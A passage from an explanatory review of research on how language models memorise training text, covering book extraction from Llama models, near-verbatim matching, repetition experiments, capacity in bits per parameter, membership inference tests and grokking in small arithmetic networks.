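| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 90.89 | 75.44 | 43.26 |
| Llama 1, 65 billion | 25.48 | 15.00 | 4.40 |
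| Pythia, 12 billion | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Size explains only part of this variation. Llama 3.1 is barely larger than the version of Llama 1 in the table but had memorised far more of the book. Llama 3.1's coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was 49.1 per cent, compared with 3.9 per cent for DeepSeek V1 and 5.8 per cent for Qwen 2.5, two models of similar size from other companies. Those companies have not disclosed whether they used Books3, so they may have trained on less of the book. A companion website gives the results for each of the 200 books.

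Coverage also depends on how much preceding text the model is given. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, it rose from about 12.5 per cent with 50 tokens to nearly 80 per cent with 800. A low figure from the standard test is therefore poor evidence that a model has not stored a book. Even with 800 tokens, though, some parts of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, a book of essays by Ta-Nehisi Coates, could not be extracted from Llama 3.1, which had memorised most of the book.

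High coverage doesn't in itself mean that anyone could get the whole book out of the model, because the program supplies a new piece of the original for every target. So the researchers tested whether Llama 3.1 could write the first Harry Potter novel when given only its opening words, "Mr. and Mrs. D", and a heading to restart it at the end of each chapter. The result was nearly identical to the book, with a similarity of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. They stress that this is an extreme case. Some of the same researchers have also reported extracting books from commercial models.

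To check that lucky guesses would not pass their threshold, Cooper and colleagues tested models on books they could not have memorised. Phi 4, a Microsoft model that was not trained on whole copyrighted books, reproduced only four small parts of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, which contained widely copied quotations, such as lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. Llama models reproduced nothing distinctive from four books published in 2025. In one of these books, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no target reached even a trillionth of the threshold.

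### Almost the same words

Requiring an exact match rules out copies that differ from the original by as little as a missing comma. The *Gatsby* example that the simple test missed differed only slightly from the original. In their work on near-verbatim extraction, Cooper and colleagues also counted continuations within five edits of the target, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token.

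There are too many such variants to check one by one. Their program builds continuations a token at a time, keeping only the 20 most probable at each step. It then adds up the probabilities of the final continuations that are close enough to the target. The sum is a lower bound, because some of the dropped continuations might also have qualified. For the *Gatsby* passage, it was 71.6 per cent, five times the probability of the exact words.

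The next table shows how much this matters for a larger sample. It gives the percentage of 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data that the researchers could extract from the 32-billion-parameter version of Ai2's Olmo 2.

| Test | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest token at every step | 0.61 | 1.62 |
| Probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42 | 2.57 |

The least strict test found about four times as many passages as the strictest. Chance matches do not explain this difference, because every test's match rate stayed close to zero on Wikipedia articles written after the model was trained.

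In *The Great Gatsby*, allowing small edits added 1,606 passages for Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. The exact text of 1,289 of them had a probability of zero. The researchers, like many users of these models, restrict each choice to the 40 most likely tokens, so a single token outside those 40 rules out the exact passage. Many of the differences were trivial, such as a space after a dash where the book has none. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned from several editions with different punctuation.

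### What makes a passage stick

Carlini and colleagues later found that larger models reproduce more of their training text, and that models reproduce a passage more readily if the training data contain many copies of it. But repeated text may differ from other text in ways that also make it easy to memorise. Software licences, for example, are both common and formulaic. To find out whether repetition itself is responsible, researchers need to control how often a model is trained on each passage.

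In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and other texts into the training data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. They decided at random whether each text would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They then compared these models with others trained on the same data without the insertions.

More copies led to stronger memorisation, and the larger model needed fewer of them. Signs of memorisation appeared well before exact recall began to improve. For Wikipedia passages, the 8-billion-parameter model's log-likelihood rose significantly at four copies, but its ability to reproduce the passages exactly only began to increase at 16.

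When the training data contained the same number of copies of a passage, a model trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than one trained on 100 billion. Wei and colleagues conclude that memorisation depends on how frequent a passage is relative to the rest of the data, so developers can reduce memorisation by adding other text.

The position of the copies in training had a large effect on how much the smaller model memorised. When all the copies came in the first quarter, checks during training showed that the model learned the passages but had forgotten them by the end, after training on other text. When the copies came in the last quarter, it memorised more than when they were spread throughout.

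These experiments help explain the link between popularity and memorisation that Chang and colleagues found. Wei and colleagues inserted passages from popular and unpopular books in the public domain, again choosing the number of copies at random. They had expected the models to memorise popular books better, because other texts in the training data discuss them more. The smaller model showed no noticeable difference and the larger one only a slight difference. If the same is true of larger models, they memorise famous books mainly because people copy and quote them so much. Cooper and colleagues' results for *Beloved* fit this explanation, since models from several companies had memorised the same two regions of the novel, both of which contain quotations common online.

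Repeating the same words strengthens a model's memory for the wording, but varying them seems to make the content easier to retrieve. In another *Hubble* experiment, a model trained on differently worded versions of biographies was better at giving personal details from a name alone than one trained on identical copies, at least when there were many versions or copies.

It is less clear why newer Llama models have memorised more of the 200 books than older ones of similar size. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, far more than it used for earlier versions, and going by the *Hubble* results, this should have reduced memorisation. Perhaps the newer data contain more copies of these books, or Meta used them more often or later in training. Outsiders can't tell, because Meta has not published the data. *Hubble*'s largest training set is also a thirtieth the size of Llama 3's, so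 its results may not hold at that scale.

### Can a model complete a passage it never saw?

A model can produce text that matches its training data without having memorised that text. The simplest case is a prompt that includes a passage and asks a chatbot to repeat it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, found that an Olmo 2 chatbot did this equally well with passages from its training data and passages from elsewhere.

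Predictable text is a more realistic problem. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters and found 151,598 passages where it could produce the second 25 tokens from the first 25. They then deleted all exact copies of these passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40 per cent of them.

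Most of these completions probably came from near-copies in the training data that had escaped deletion. Liu and colleagues found such near-copies for every passage whose origin they investigated. Near-copies are likely to be common for this kind of text. When *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the set-up with a small Olmo 2 model, many of the memorised passages were software licences and other boilerplate, which exist in many slightly different versions.

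Liu and colleagues also tried a much stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a passage. The new model still completed about 1 per cent. These were mostly passages that follow a pattern, such as counting in Roman numerals, so here the model was generalising from a rule.

They also showed that someone could deliberately exploit this gap. They took recent texts of about 1,000 characters and made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each, for example by replacing around half of the tokens at random. After brief further training on the damaged copies of one text, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could complete the original word for word, although a search of the training data for long exact matches would have found nothing.

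Liu and colleagues conclude that looking for shared strings of tokens, the usual way of deciding whether a text was in the training data, is inadequate. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* disputes the further conclusion that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorisation. It argues that a model that has seen a near-copy has seen the text, so most of Liu and colleagues' examples are cases of memorisation. This seems right for a licence with a changed date. But on this view, a successful extraction shows that the model learned from something very like the passage, not necessarily from the particular book or website that contains it.

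### How likely is too likely to be chance?

The remaining difficulty is telling memorised text from text that is merely predictable. Cooper and colleagues propose comparing each passage with similar ones that the model cannot have seen. They tested the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 2 on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles written afterwards. The model picked the most likely token at every step.

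When the target was ten tokens long, the model reproduced 7.54 per cent of the passages from its training data. But it also reproduced about 1.84 per cent of the new passages, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions could be ordinary prediction. With 50-token targets, it reproduced 0.74 per cent of the training passages and 0.04 per cent of the new ones. The 0.04 per cent was a single passage, which turned out to be in the training data.

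The same comparison can be made with probabilities. If N is the number of unseen passages, the result for a passage under test is

p-value = (1 + number of unseen passages with at least as high a probability) / (N + 1)

Suppose four of 5,000 unseen passages have a probability at least as high as the one under test. The p-value is then 5/5,001, or about 0.1 per cent. If the researchers count a passage as memorised only when its p-value is this low or lower, they will wrongly count about one unseen passage in a thousand. Short targets produce more matches, but each match is much weaker evidence. After subtracting the expected errors, the researchers found evidence of memorisation at this level in 2.64 per cent of the 50-token targets but only 1.06 per cent of the ten-token ones.

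Cooper and colleagues extend this criticism to the name cloze, whose target is a single word. Chang and colleagues did not run the test on books that could not have been in the models' training data, but *OWL* did, and the scores were close to zero. The test therefore does seem to detect knowledge of a book. The criticism is stronger against the claim that a correct name shows memorisation of the passage itself.

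For whole books, the researchers compared a title in Llama 3.1's training data with a later book by the same author. They paired *The Hunger Games*, for example, with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, which Suzanne Collins published after the model was trained. They removed the later book's quotations from older works, such as Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", and set the threshold at the highest probability of any remaining passage. The thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, far below the 0.1 per cent threshold in the 200-book study.

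By this standard, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3 per cent of *The Hunger Games* and 31.3 per cent of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but effectively nothing of *Killer Instinct*. Each threshold is based on a single later book, which may be less predictable than the one being tested. But the conclusion does not depend much on the exact threshold. When the researchers made it 100,000 times higher, 55.6 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* still passed.

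Most of this memorised text would never appear in practice. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to produce with 95 per cent certainty. At a thousand attempts a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With 100,000 attempts per passage, one could expect to extract only 12.3 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* exactly, or 18.7 per cent with up to five edits. Cooper and colleagues therefore want to reserve the term "extractable memorisation" for text whose probability is both too high for chance and high enough for someone to obtain it.

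Lawyers disagree about whether a model that has memorised a book is itself a copy of it. Some argue that a model with the text stored in its parameters meets the US Copyright Act's definition of a copy, even if nobody can extract the text, while AI companies tend to describe models as holding only statistical correlations. The 200-book study reports that US courts had so far not been receptive to the idea that a model is a derivative work of its training data, and that if courts did accept it, a developer could still claim fair use.

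## How much can a model store?

Extraction can show that a model has stored particular passages, but not how much it has stored in total. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) set out to measure that total in bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. They begin by arguing that output alone is weak evidence of memorisation, since a model that gives the correct 31-digit value of 2 to the power 100 may have seen the number in training or calculated it.

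### Counting the bits a model saves

Any program that predicts text can also compress it, by using short codes for likely text and long codes for unlikely text. A text with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes 10 bits. A model that has stored a passage gives it a high probability and needs few bits for it. Morris and colleagues define memorisation as the number of bits the model saves:

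memorisation = H(x) − H(x | model)

H(x) is the length of the shortest description of the text x, and H(x | model) is the length of the shortest description of x for someone who also has the model.

This saving includes more than storage, because a model that has learned English can compress an English sentence it has never seen. Morris and colleagues therefore add a reference model, which represents the general patterns in the data. They count only what the model saves beyond it:

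unintended memorisation = H(x | reference) − H(x | reference and model)

The rest of the saving counts as generalisation. If the reference model can also work out 2 to the power 100, a correct answer adds nothing to unintended memorisation.

No program can find the shortest description of every text, so the researchers estimate these lengths from log-likelihoods. When both models are available, they use whichever gives the text the higher probability. The estimate then becomes

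unintended memorisation ≈ max(0, log₂ p_model(x) − log₂ p_reference(x))

Suppose a passage takes 120 bits to encode with the reference model and 90 bits with the model under test. The model under test has then memorised 30 bits of the passage.

The result depends on which reference model is used. If the reference model has stored "To be or not to be", a second model that has also stored the line saves nothing extra, so its measured unintended memorisation of the line is zero. The measure can therefore miss verbatim memorisation of famous texts.

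### Strings with no rule to learn

Random strings avoid this difficulty. If a program picks every token at random, no pattern connects one string with another, so a model can save bits only by storing the strings. The reference is also exact. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) describes a version of the test in which each string has 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token takes 11 bits, so each string takes 704 bits.

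Morris and colleagues trained small GPT-style models on larger and larger sets of such strings. The number of stored bits grew with the set at first, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a million parameters can hold the equivalent of about 5,100 strings.

Each parameter in these models took up 16 bits of computer memory, so most of that space did not go towards storing strings. Using 32 bits instead raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

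The figure also depends on how long training lasts. When Tan and colleagues trained all the parameters of a 2.2-million-parameter model on random strings, it stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. This broadly confirms the original estimate by Morris and colleagues, who trained each model for a million steps. But these measurements only show how much a model stored under a particular training method, and its parameters might be able to hold more.

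A different task can give a much lower figure. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, used the same approach and measured about 0.785 bits per parameter in small networks that had to learn a random answer to each of many short arithmetic-like questions. Storage may be less efficient here because each example contains only one unpredictable token and the questions are very similar. So 3.6 bits per parameter is a reasonable figure for GPT-type models that store random text, but it isn't a constant for all networks and tasks.

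How much of its capacity a model uses also depends on the kind of training. Tan and colleagues studied adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters trained while the original model stays unchanged. Adapters trained on random strings stored 2 to 3.4 bits per parameter. The researchers then hid secret codes among ordinary training examples. An adapter trained to imitate the given answers stored 92 per cent of the information in two-digit codes. One trained by reinforcement, which rewards the model's own correct answers, stored none, because it hardly ever produced a code and so was hardly ever rewarded for one.

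Reinforcement still led to some storage. On three-digit addition, where the model often produced the right answer anyway, the adapter trained by reinforcement stored about 57 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples. The adapter trained by imitation stored about 193 bits and had similar accuracy on new sums.

### What happens when the capacity is full

Real text contains patterns, so a model can save bits either by storing passages or by learning what they have in common. Morris and colleagues trained models on increasingly large sets of deduplicated web text. Their reference was a large model trained on the full range of the data. Unintended memorisation grew with the size of the training set until it approached the capacity they had measured with random strings. With still more text, memorisation fell as the models relied less on individual passages and more on shared patterns.

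The models' loss on unseen text (their average penalty for wrong predictions) showed a pattern called double descent. As a model gets more data or more parameters, the loss falls, rises for a while and then falls again. The usual explanation is that predictions are worst when a network has only just enough capacity to fit its training data, because it then has to fit every oddity and has no spare capacity to do so smoothly.

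Morris and colleagues found that double descent occurred where the information in the training set began to exceed the model's capacity. They suggest that a model which can no longer store each passage separately has to use the same information for many passages to save space, and that this leads it to generalise.

They call this change "grokking", although it comes from enlarging the dataset. The word usually means a sudden rise in accuracy on unseen cases when training continues on the same data long after the network has fitted it. The abstract of the 2026 conference version, *How much can language models memorize?*, drops the word.

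Filling a model's memory may encourage it to generalise, but models can also generalise before their memory is full. Song and Ye found that small networks learned an arithmetic rule straight away, even when they had ample capacity to memorise the training examples.

### Fifteen trillion tokens and 3.6 gigabytes

The smallest model in the first Llama 3 release has 8 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 29 billion bits (3.6 gigabytes), or about one bit for every 520 training tokens. This estimate extrapolates from far smaller models, and nobody has measured the capacity of an 8-billion-parameter model in this way. But even with ten times that capacity, the model could have stored only a tiny part of its training text.

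An average of 0.002 bits is compatible with the finding that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had stored a few books almost whole, because a book needs very little of a model's total capacity. Suppose a novel has 100,000 tokens and storing it takes 3 bits per token beyond what a model can predict from its general knowledge of English. The novel then takes 300,000 bits, about a hundred-thousandth of the smaller model's capacity. A thousand such novels would take about 1 per cent, and the larger model has nearly nine times as much capacity.

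A model can therefore store some books as long as it stores almost nothing of most other texts. Repetition largely determines which texts it stores, as the *Hubble* experiments showed. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by rerunning the last 50 billion tokens of the official training run for Ai2's OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters. They inserted one document from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents, choosing between the two by coin toss. The rest of the training data stayed the same, so they could compare the resulting model with the one Ai2 had released.

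In the main group of 4,832 pairs, where the model was trained once on the inserted document, the document's log-likelihood rose by an average of 0.032 bits per token more than its partner's. For scientific papers, the effect grew in proportion to the number of copies, from 0.033 bits per token with one copy to about 1.05 with 32. If this continued, about 90 copies would give the 3 bits per token needed for the novel. This estimate is rough because all the copies came near the end of training, when there was little time to forget them.

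Forgetting has to happen on a large scale. OLMo 2 had already trained on 4 trillion tokens before this stage. If each token had left a lasting trace of 0.032 bits, the model would have had to store about 128 billion bits, roughly 35 times what a billion parameters can hold at 3.6 bits each. Documents that Banaei and colleagues inserted in the first 4,000 of nearly 24,000 training steps had kept at most 21 per cent of their peak effect by the end.

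### Two bits of fact per parameter

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measures the storage of facts instead of strings. It uses up to 20 million invented people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun. A program turned these details into short biographies with varied wording. Excluding the name, each person's details add up to about 47.6 bits of information, including about 8.2 bits for a choice among 300 universities and about 6.6 for a choice among 100 subjects.

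The researchers trained models on the biographies and measured how well they predicted the names and details. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models of various sizes and designs stored about 2 bits of fact per parameter, and none of the GPT-2 models in the main experiment exceeded 2.3. When each fact appeared 100 times, the models stored about 1 bit per parameter.

Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 is lower than 3.6 largely because they count only the names and details that carry facts. A model also uses capacity to learn the wording of the biographies, which they don't count. In a random string, by contrast, every token counts. The training also differed, so the gap between the figures doesn't show exactly how much capacity the wording takes up. The two figures measure different things, and the lower one is more relevant to facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which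 uses factual capacity to estimate the undisclosed sizes of models, nevertheless treats the higher figure as a refinement of the lower one.

At the lower figure of 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits of factual knowledge, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks contain. This assumes ideal training data. When they mixed the biographies with seven times as much useless text, and each fact appeared 100 times, the models stored only a twentieth as much. Putting a marker at the start of each useful text, much as a web address would identify a page from Wikipedia, raised this to half. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites a far less optimistic estimate by Lu and colleagues, who calculated that storing every fact in Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

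Capacity in bits measures how much information a model encodes, not how much it can recall. Models that saw each biography in only one wording stored nearly as many bits per parameter as models that saw more than one, but Allen-Zhu and Li's earlier work found that models trained on single-wording data could answer almost no questions about the people.

### Was this text in the training data?

If a model retains so little of an average text, it should be hard to tell from the model whether that text was in its training data, a task called membership inference. Morris and colleagues trained models on datasets of many sizes and fitted a law that predicts how well a simple test works from the model's capacity and the amount of data. For a model of fixed size, more data makes detection harder. The law's predictions were roughly right for models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. The law implies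 that the test should do no better than chance on an average text once training uses a hundred or more tokens per parameter. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

Several earlier studies reported much better results, but the texts they used were easy to tell apart without the model. One widely used test compares Wikipedia articles written before 2017 with articles written after the start of 2023. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a program that only counts words, without using the language model. It identified 94.7 per cent of the older articles while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the newer ones.

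*CheckMIABench* avoids the problem by pausing partway through a model's training. Because the developers had shuffled the data, the texts before and after that point are of the same kind. The paper tests six detection methods on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each method's score is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random training text above a random unseen one, where 0.5 is chance. All the scores were between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly better than chance.

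More powerful methods do detect some signal of whether a text was in the training data. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models to compare how models score a text when trained with and without it. Under typical training conditions, the AUC stayed below 0.7. Training on the same data repeatedly made detection easier, and for one model the AUC reached 0.797 after ten passes.

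Detection can also find measurable traces of texts that a model would practically never reproduce. Of the 1,000 texts that this method rated most likely to be training data, 713 were, but even the easiest of these to extract would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of producing it. A model can also complete a passage without having memorised it. Models trained on Morris and colleagues' largest datasets completed unseen passages about as often as training passages, so those completions were due to generalisation.

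Banaei and colleagues used the best possible reference, a model with the same training except for the inserted documents, and got an AUC of 0.767 for documents seen once. But at a threshold that wrongly flags 1 per cent of unseen documents, the standard comparison caught only 3.8 per cent of the inserted ones. If only 0.2 per cent of the documents tested had been in the training data, more than 99 per cent of those flagged would be false positives.

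Repeated documents are much easier to detect. The table shows the results for scientific papers at the same 1 per cent threshold.

| Copies in training | Extra log-likelihood (bits per token) | Papers detected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.033 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.057 | 14 |
| 4 | 0.116 | 41 |
| 8 | 0.230 | 79 |

With two or more copies there were only about 100 pairs at each level, so one or two documents determine the threshold, and these percentages are approximate.

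Short, formulaic texts are another exception. When the researchers set a separate threshold for each type of document, they detected 52 per cent of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange after a single exposure, but only 5.5 per cent of scientific papers. Detection can also work better after further training on a narrow dataset. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.74 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 after such training, though its method detected only about 12 per cent of the training texts at the 1 per cent threshold.

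It is easier to tell whether a model trained on a whole collection, such as a newspaper's archive or a set of test questions, than whether it trained on a single text. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting test questions in training data, describes individual texts as close to undetectable but notes that many weak signals can add up to a clear one. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, 13 pairs of documents were enough for an 80 per cent chance of a significant result. It took 14 pairs when the reference was a model trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 when it was an earlier public version of the model.

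Such a test needs similar documents that were certainly not in the training data. The model's predictions improved by about 0.061 bits per token even on scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues had never inserted, because it had trained on similar papers. This is nearly twice the effect of inserting a paper once. If a model predicted a publisher's articles unusually well and the publisher had no comparable unseen articles, it could easily mistake the model's familiarity with the genre for proof that the model had trained on those articles. Adding more articles to the comparison would not remove the error.

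## How does a network move from memorising to generalising?

A network that has memorised its training examples may still learn the rule behind them if training continues. When this happens late and suddenly, it is called grokking. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first described it in *Grokking*, using small networks trained to complete tables of arithmetic. These networks are easy to study because researchers know the rule in advance and can inspect every parameter.

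One table covered division modulo 97. In this arithmetic, numbers wrap round to 0 after 96, as hours wrap round after 12, and dividing x by y means finding the number that gives x when multiplied by y. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no digits. It trained on half of the table and got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising to the other half before about step 100,000, and it took close to a million steps to get nearly all of that half right.

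The delay between memorising and generalising depends heavily on the amount of training data. When the network trained on about 25 to 30 per cent of the entries in one table, removing 1 per cent of the training data lengthened the typical time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. With much more data, accuracy on seen and unseen entries rose at closer to the same time.

### Thirty digits, of which three matter

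A second interactive essay from Google PAIR, *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023), uses an even simpler task to show what happens during the delay. The network receives a string of thirty 1s and 0s and has to predict whether the first three digits contain an odd number of 1s. For example, a string that begins 010 has the label 1, and one that begins 000 has the label 0. The other 27 digits are random and don't affect the label. The network trains on a fixed set of 1,200 of the roughly one billion possible strings.

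A network can fit these 1,200 strings in two ways. It can learn the rule, which works for all of them because the first three digits have only eight combinations. It can also memorise each string's label, using the irrelevant digits to tell the strings apart, because thirty random digits make almost every string unique. At first the network memorises. Its accuracy rises on the training strings but stays at chance on new ones, and it has large weights on digits all along the string.

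The network later drops these connections because of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In this task, the training software minimises

total penalty = penalty for wrong predictions + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … )

where the w's are the weights and λ sets the strength of the decay. Once the network labels the training strings correctly, the first part is already small, and shrinking the weights becomes an effective way to reduce the total. Weights on the first three digits help with every string. Weights on the other 27 help only with memorised ones, so they cost more than they contribute, and training gradually pushes them to almost zero. The penalty for wrong predictions on the training strings even rises slightly before the network generalises, as the network exchanges some confidence in its answers for smaller weights.

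Accuracy on new strings jumps, but most of the weights change smoothly from one solution to the other. The jump comes when weight decay removes the last connections to the irrelevant digits. Accuracy also makes gradual change look abrupt, because it depends only on which label is more probable. If the probability of the right label for a string rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the answer switches from wrong to right. But this can't fully explain the jump, because the average penalty on new strings also drops sharply and has no such threshold.

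### Addition on a circle

The essay's other task is addition modulo 67, where 40 + 50 is 23. The network has 24 neurons and one weight per neuron for each number from 0 to 66. To add a and b, it adds the weights for a to the weights for b, replaces negative results with zero, and compares the resulting 24 numbers with another set of 24 weights for each possible answer. It predicts the answer whose weights match best.

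Here too, the network first memorises its training pairs, and its weights look like noise. As accuracy on unseen pairs rises, a pattern appears in which a neuron's weights for the numbers 0 to 66, taken in order, rise and fall in several regular waves.

Waves suit this task because addition modulo 67 is like moving round a circle. If the 67 numbers are spaced evenly on a circle, with n at the angle 2πn/67, adding two numbers means adding their angles, and a full turn subtracts 67. Pearce and colleagues show that five neurons are enough to do this exactly, provided each neuron squares its input instead of replacing negative values with zero.

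Let ω = 2π/67, the angle between neighbouring numbers, and let θ = 2π/5, the angle between neighbouring neurons. The neurons have the numbers i = 0 to 4. Neuron i receives cos(aω − iθ) + cos(bω − iθ) and squares it. Its weight for a candidate answer c is cos(cω − 2iθ). The score of c is the sum over the five neurons:

score(c) = Σ [cos(aω − iθ) + cos(bω − iθ)]² × cos(cω − 2iθ)

A standard identity turns the sum inside the brackets into a product:

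2 cos((a − b)ω/2) × cos((a + b)ω/2 − iθ)

The first cosine is the same for every neuron, so it can wait outside the sum. That leaves the square of the second cosine, multiplied by the weight for c. The identity cos²x × cos y = ¼[2 cos y + cos(2x − y) + cos(2x + y)] splits this into three terms for each neuron, apart from the factor of ¼:

- 2 cos(cω − 2iθ)
- cos((a + b − c)ω)
- cos((a + b + c)ω − 4iθ)

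The top and bottom terms depend on i. Over the five neurons, their angles are evenly spaced round the circle, so the cosines add up to zero. (With four neurons, 4iθ would always be a whole number of turns, and the bottom terms would not cancel.) The middle term does not contain i, so it simply appears five times. The result is

score(c) = 5 × cos²((a − b)π/67) × cos(2π(a + b − c)/67)

The squared factor is the same for every candidate. It is never zero, because that would require a and b to differ by half an odd multiple of 67, which is not a whole number. The last factor reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of 67, which is when c is the right answer.

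For 40 + 50 modulo 67, the right answer, 23, scores about 3.98, while 22 and 24 score about 3.96. A network could widen this margin with larger weights, but weight decay penalises them. It can instead widen the margin by combining waves of several frequencies, each of which completes a different number of cycles as the candidate answer c runs from 0 to 66. The waves all peak at the right answer but mostly differ elsewhere. At frequency 26, for example, 22 and 24 have negative scores.

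### The same waves in trained networks

To check whether the 24-neuron network had learned this solution, Pearce and colleagues used a Fourier transform, which breaks a sequence of numbers into waves. They grouped the neurons by the frequency of their strongest wave, which was 4, 5, 7 or 26. When they plotted the neurons of each group by direction, the points formed the same star shapes as in the five-neuron solution, and each group's combined output was close to the predicted wave. Other training runs produced other sets of frequencies. The trained network does not square its inputs, so it only approximates the exact solution.

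Earlier that year, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, had found such waves in a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They trained it on 30 per cent of the possible sums modulo 113, and the trained network used five main frequencies. Removing any one of these from its output made its predictions much worse. Removing everything except the five reduced the penalty by 70 per cent. These results are stronger evidence than a matching pattern in the weights, because they show that the network's answers depend on the waves.

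Nanda and colleagues also tracked the waves through training by measuring how well the network did on its training pairs without the five frequencies, and how well it did with only those frequencies.

| Phase | Passes through the training data | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | The network fits the training pairs without using the five frequencies |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | The network relies increasingly on the five frequencies; performance on unseen pairs stays poor |
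| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Weight decay removes what the network had memorised; performance on unseen pairs improves suddenly |

The network was therefore building the rule for about 8,000 passes before its answers to unseen sums showed any sign of it. During that time, the memorised solution still interfered with the new one. However, the researchers could make these measurements only because they already knew which frequencies the finished network would use, and they had no general way to predict when the jump would happen.

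Researchers can also overlook a rule by searching for the wrong pattern. Networks that had learned multiplication seemed to use nearly all frequencies, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that they too use only a few frequencies when the numbers are rearranged as successive powers of one number. For instance, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3 modulo 7. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying the numbers means adding the exponents, so the network can use the method for addition.

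### Why memorising comes first and does not last

Pearce and colleagues mention a theory that networks memorise first because there may be many more ways to memorise a training set than to generalise from it. Training would then be more likely to find a memorising solution early on. The theory doesn't explain why further training would replace a solution that already fits the data.

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) use "circuit" for a mechanism inside the network that computes an answer, and call a circuit efficient if it can strongly favour that answer with small weights. They argue that grokking occurs when the generalising circuit is more efficient than the memorising one but develops more slowly. The network therefore memorises first. As the generalising circuit develops, training with weight decay strengthens it and weakens the memorising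 circuit, because the network can then reach the same confidence with smaller weights.

Whether memorising or using a rule is more efficient depends on the size of the training set. A memorising circuit has to store something more for each new example, whereas a rule already covers it. So there should be a critical size above which the rule becomes more efficient than memorising.

Varma and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113. As the training set grew, networks trained on random answers, which they could only memorise, needed larger weights to reach the same confidence, but networks that used the rule did not.

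The theory also predicted that a network could lose a rule it had learned. The researchers took networks with perfect accuracy on unseen sums and continued to train them on only part of the data. When this part was small enough, accuracy on the remaining sums fell to almost zero, which they call ungrokking. The critical size, below which this happened, was the same whatever the strength of weight decay, as the theory had predicted. Near that size, they expected that some networks might end up with a mixture of both circuits. At least six of 200 runs clearly did, and one of them levelled off at 83 per cent accuracy on unseen sums.

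These predictions make the account persuasive for networks trained with weight decay, but grokking can happen without it. Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step run on division. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete and suspect that other features of training can also favour efficient circuits. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simple mathematical model in which grokking occurs without weight decay.

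Grokking can occur without a neural network. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, observed it in linear regression, a basic statistical method. They also induced it in arithmetic tasks by adding irrelevant inputs, which resemble the 27 random digits in the PAIR example.

Varma and colleagues do not explain why the generalising circuit develops more slowly. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) describes the length of the delay as a question that earlier work left unresolved.

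### When grokking does not happen

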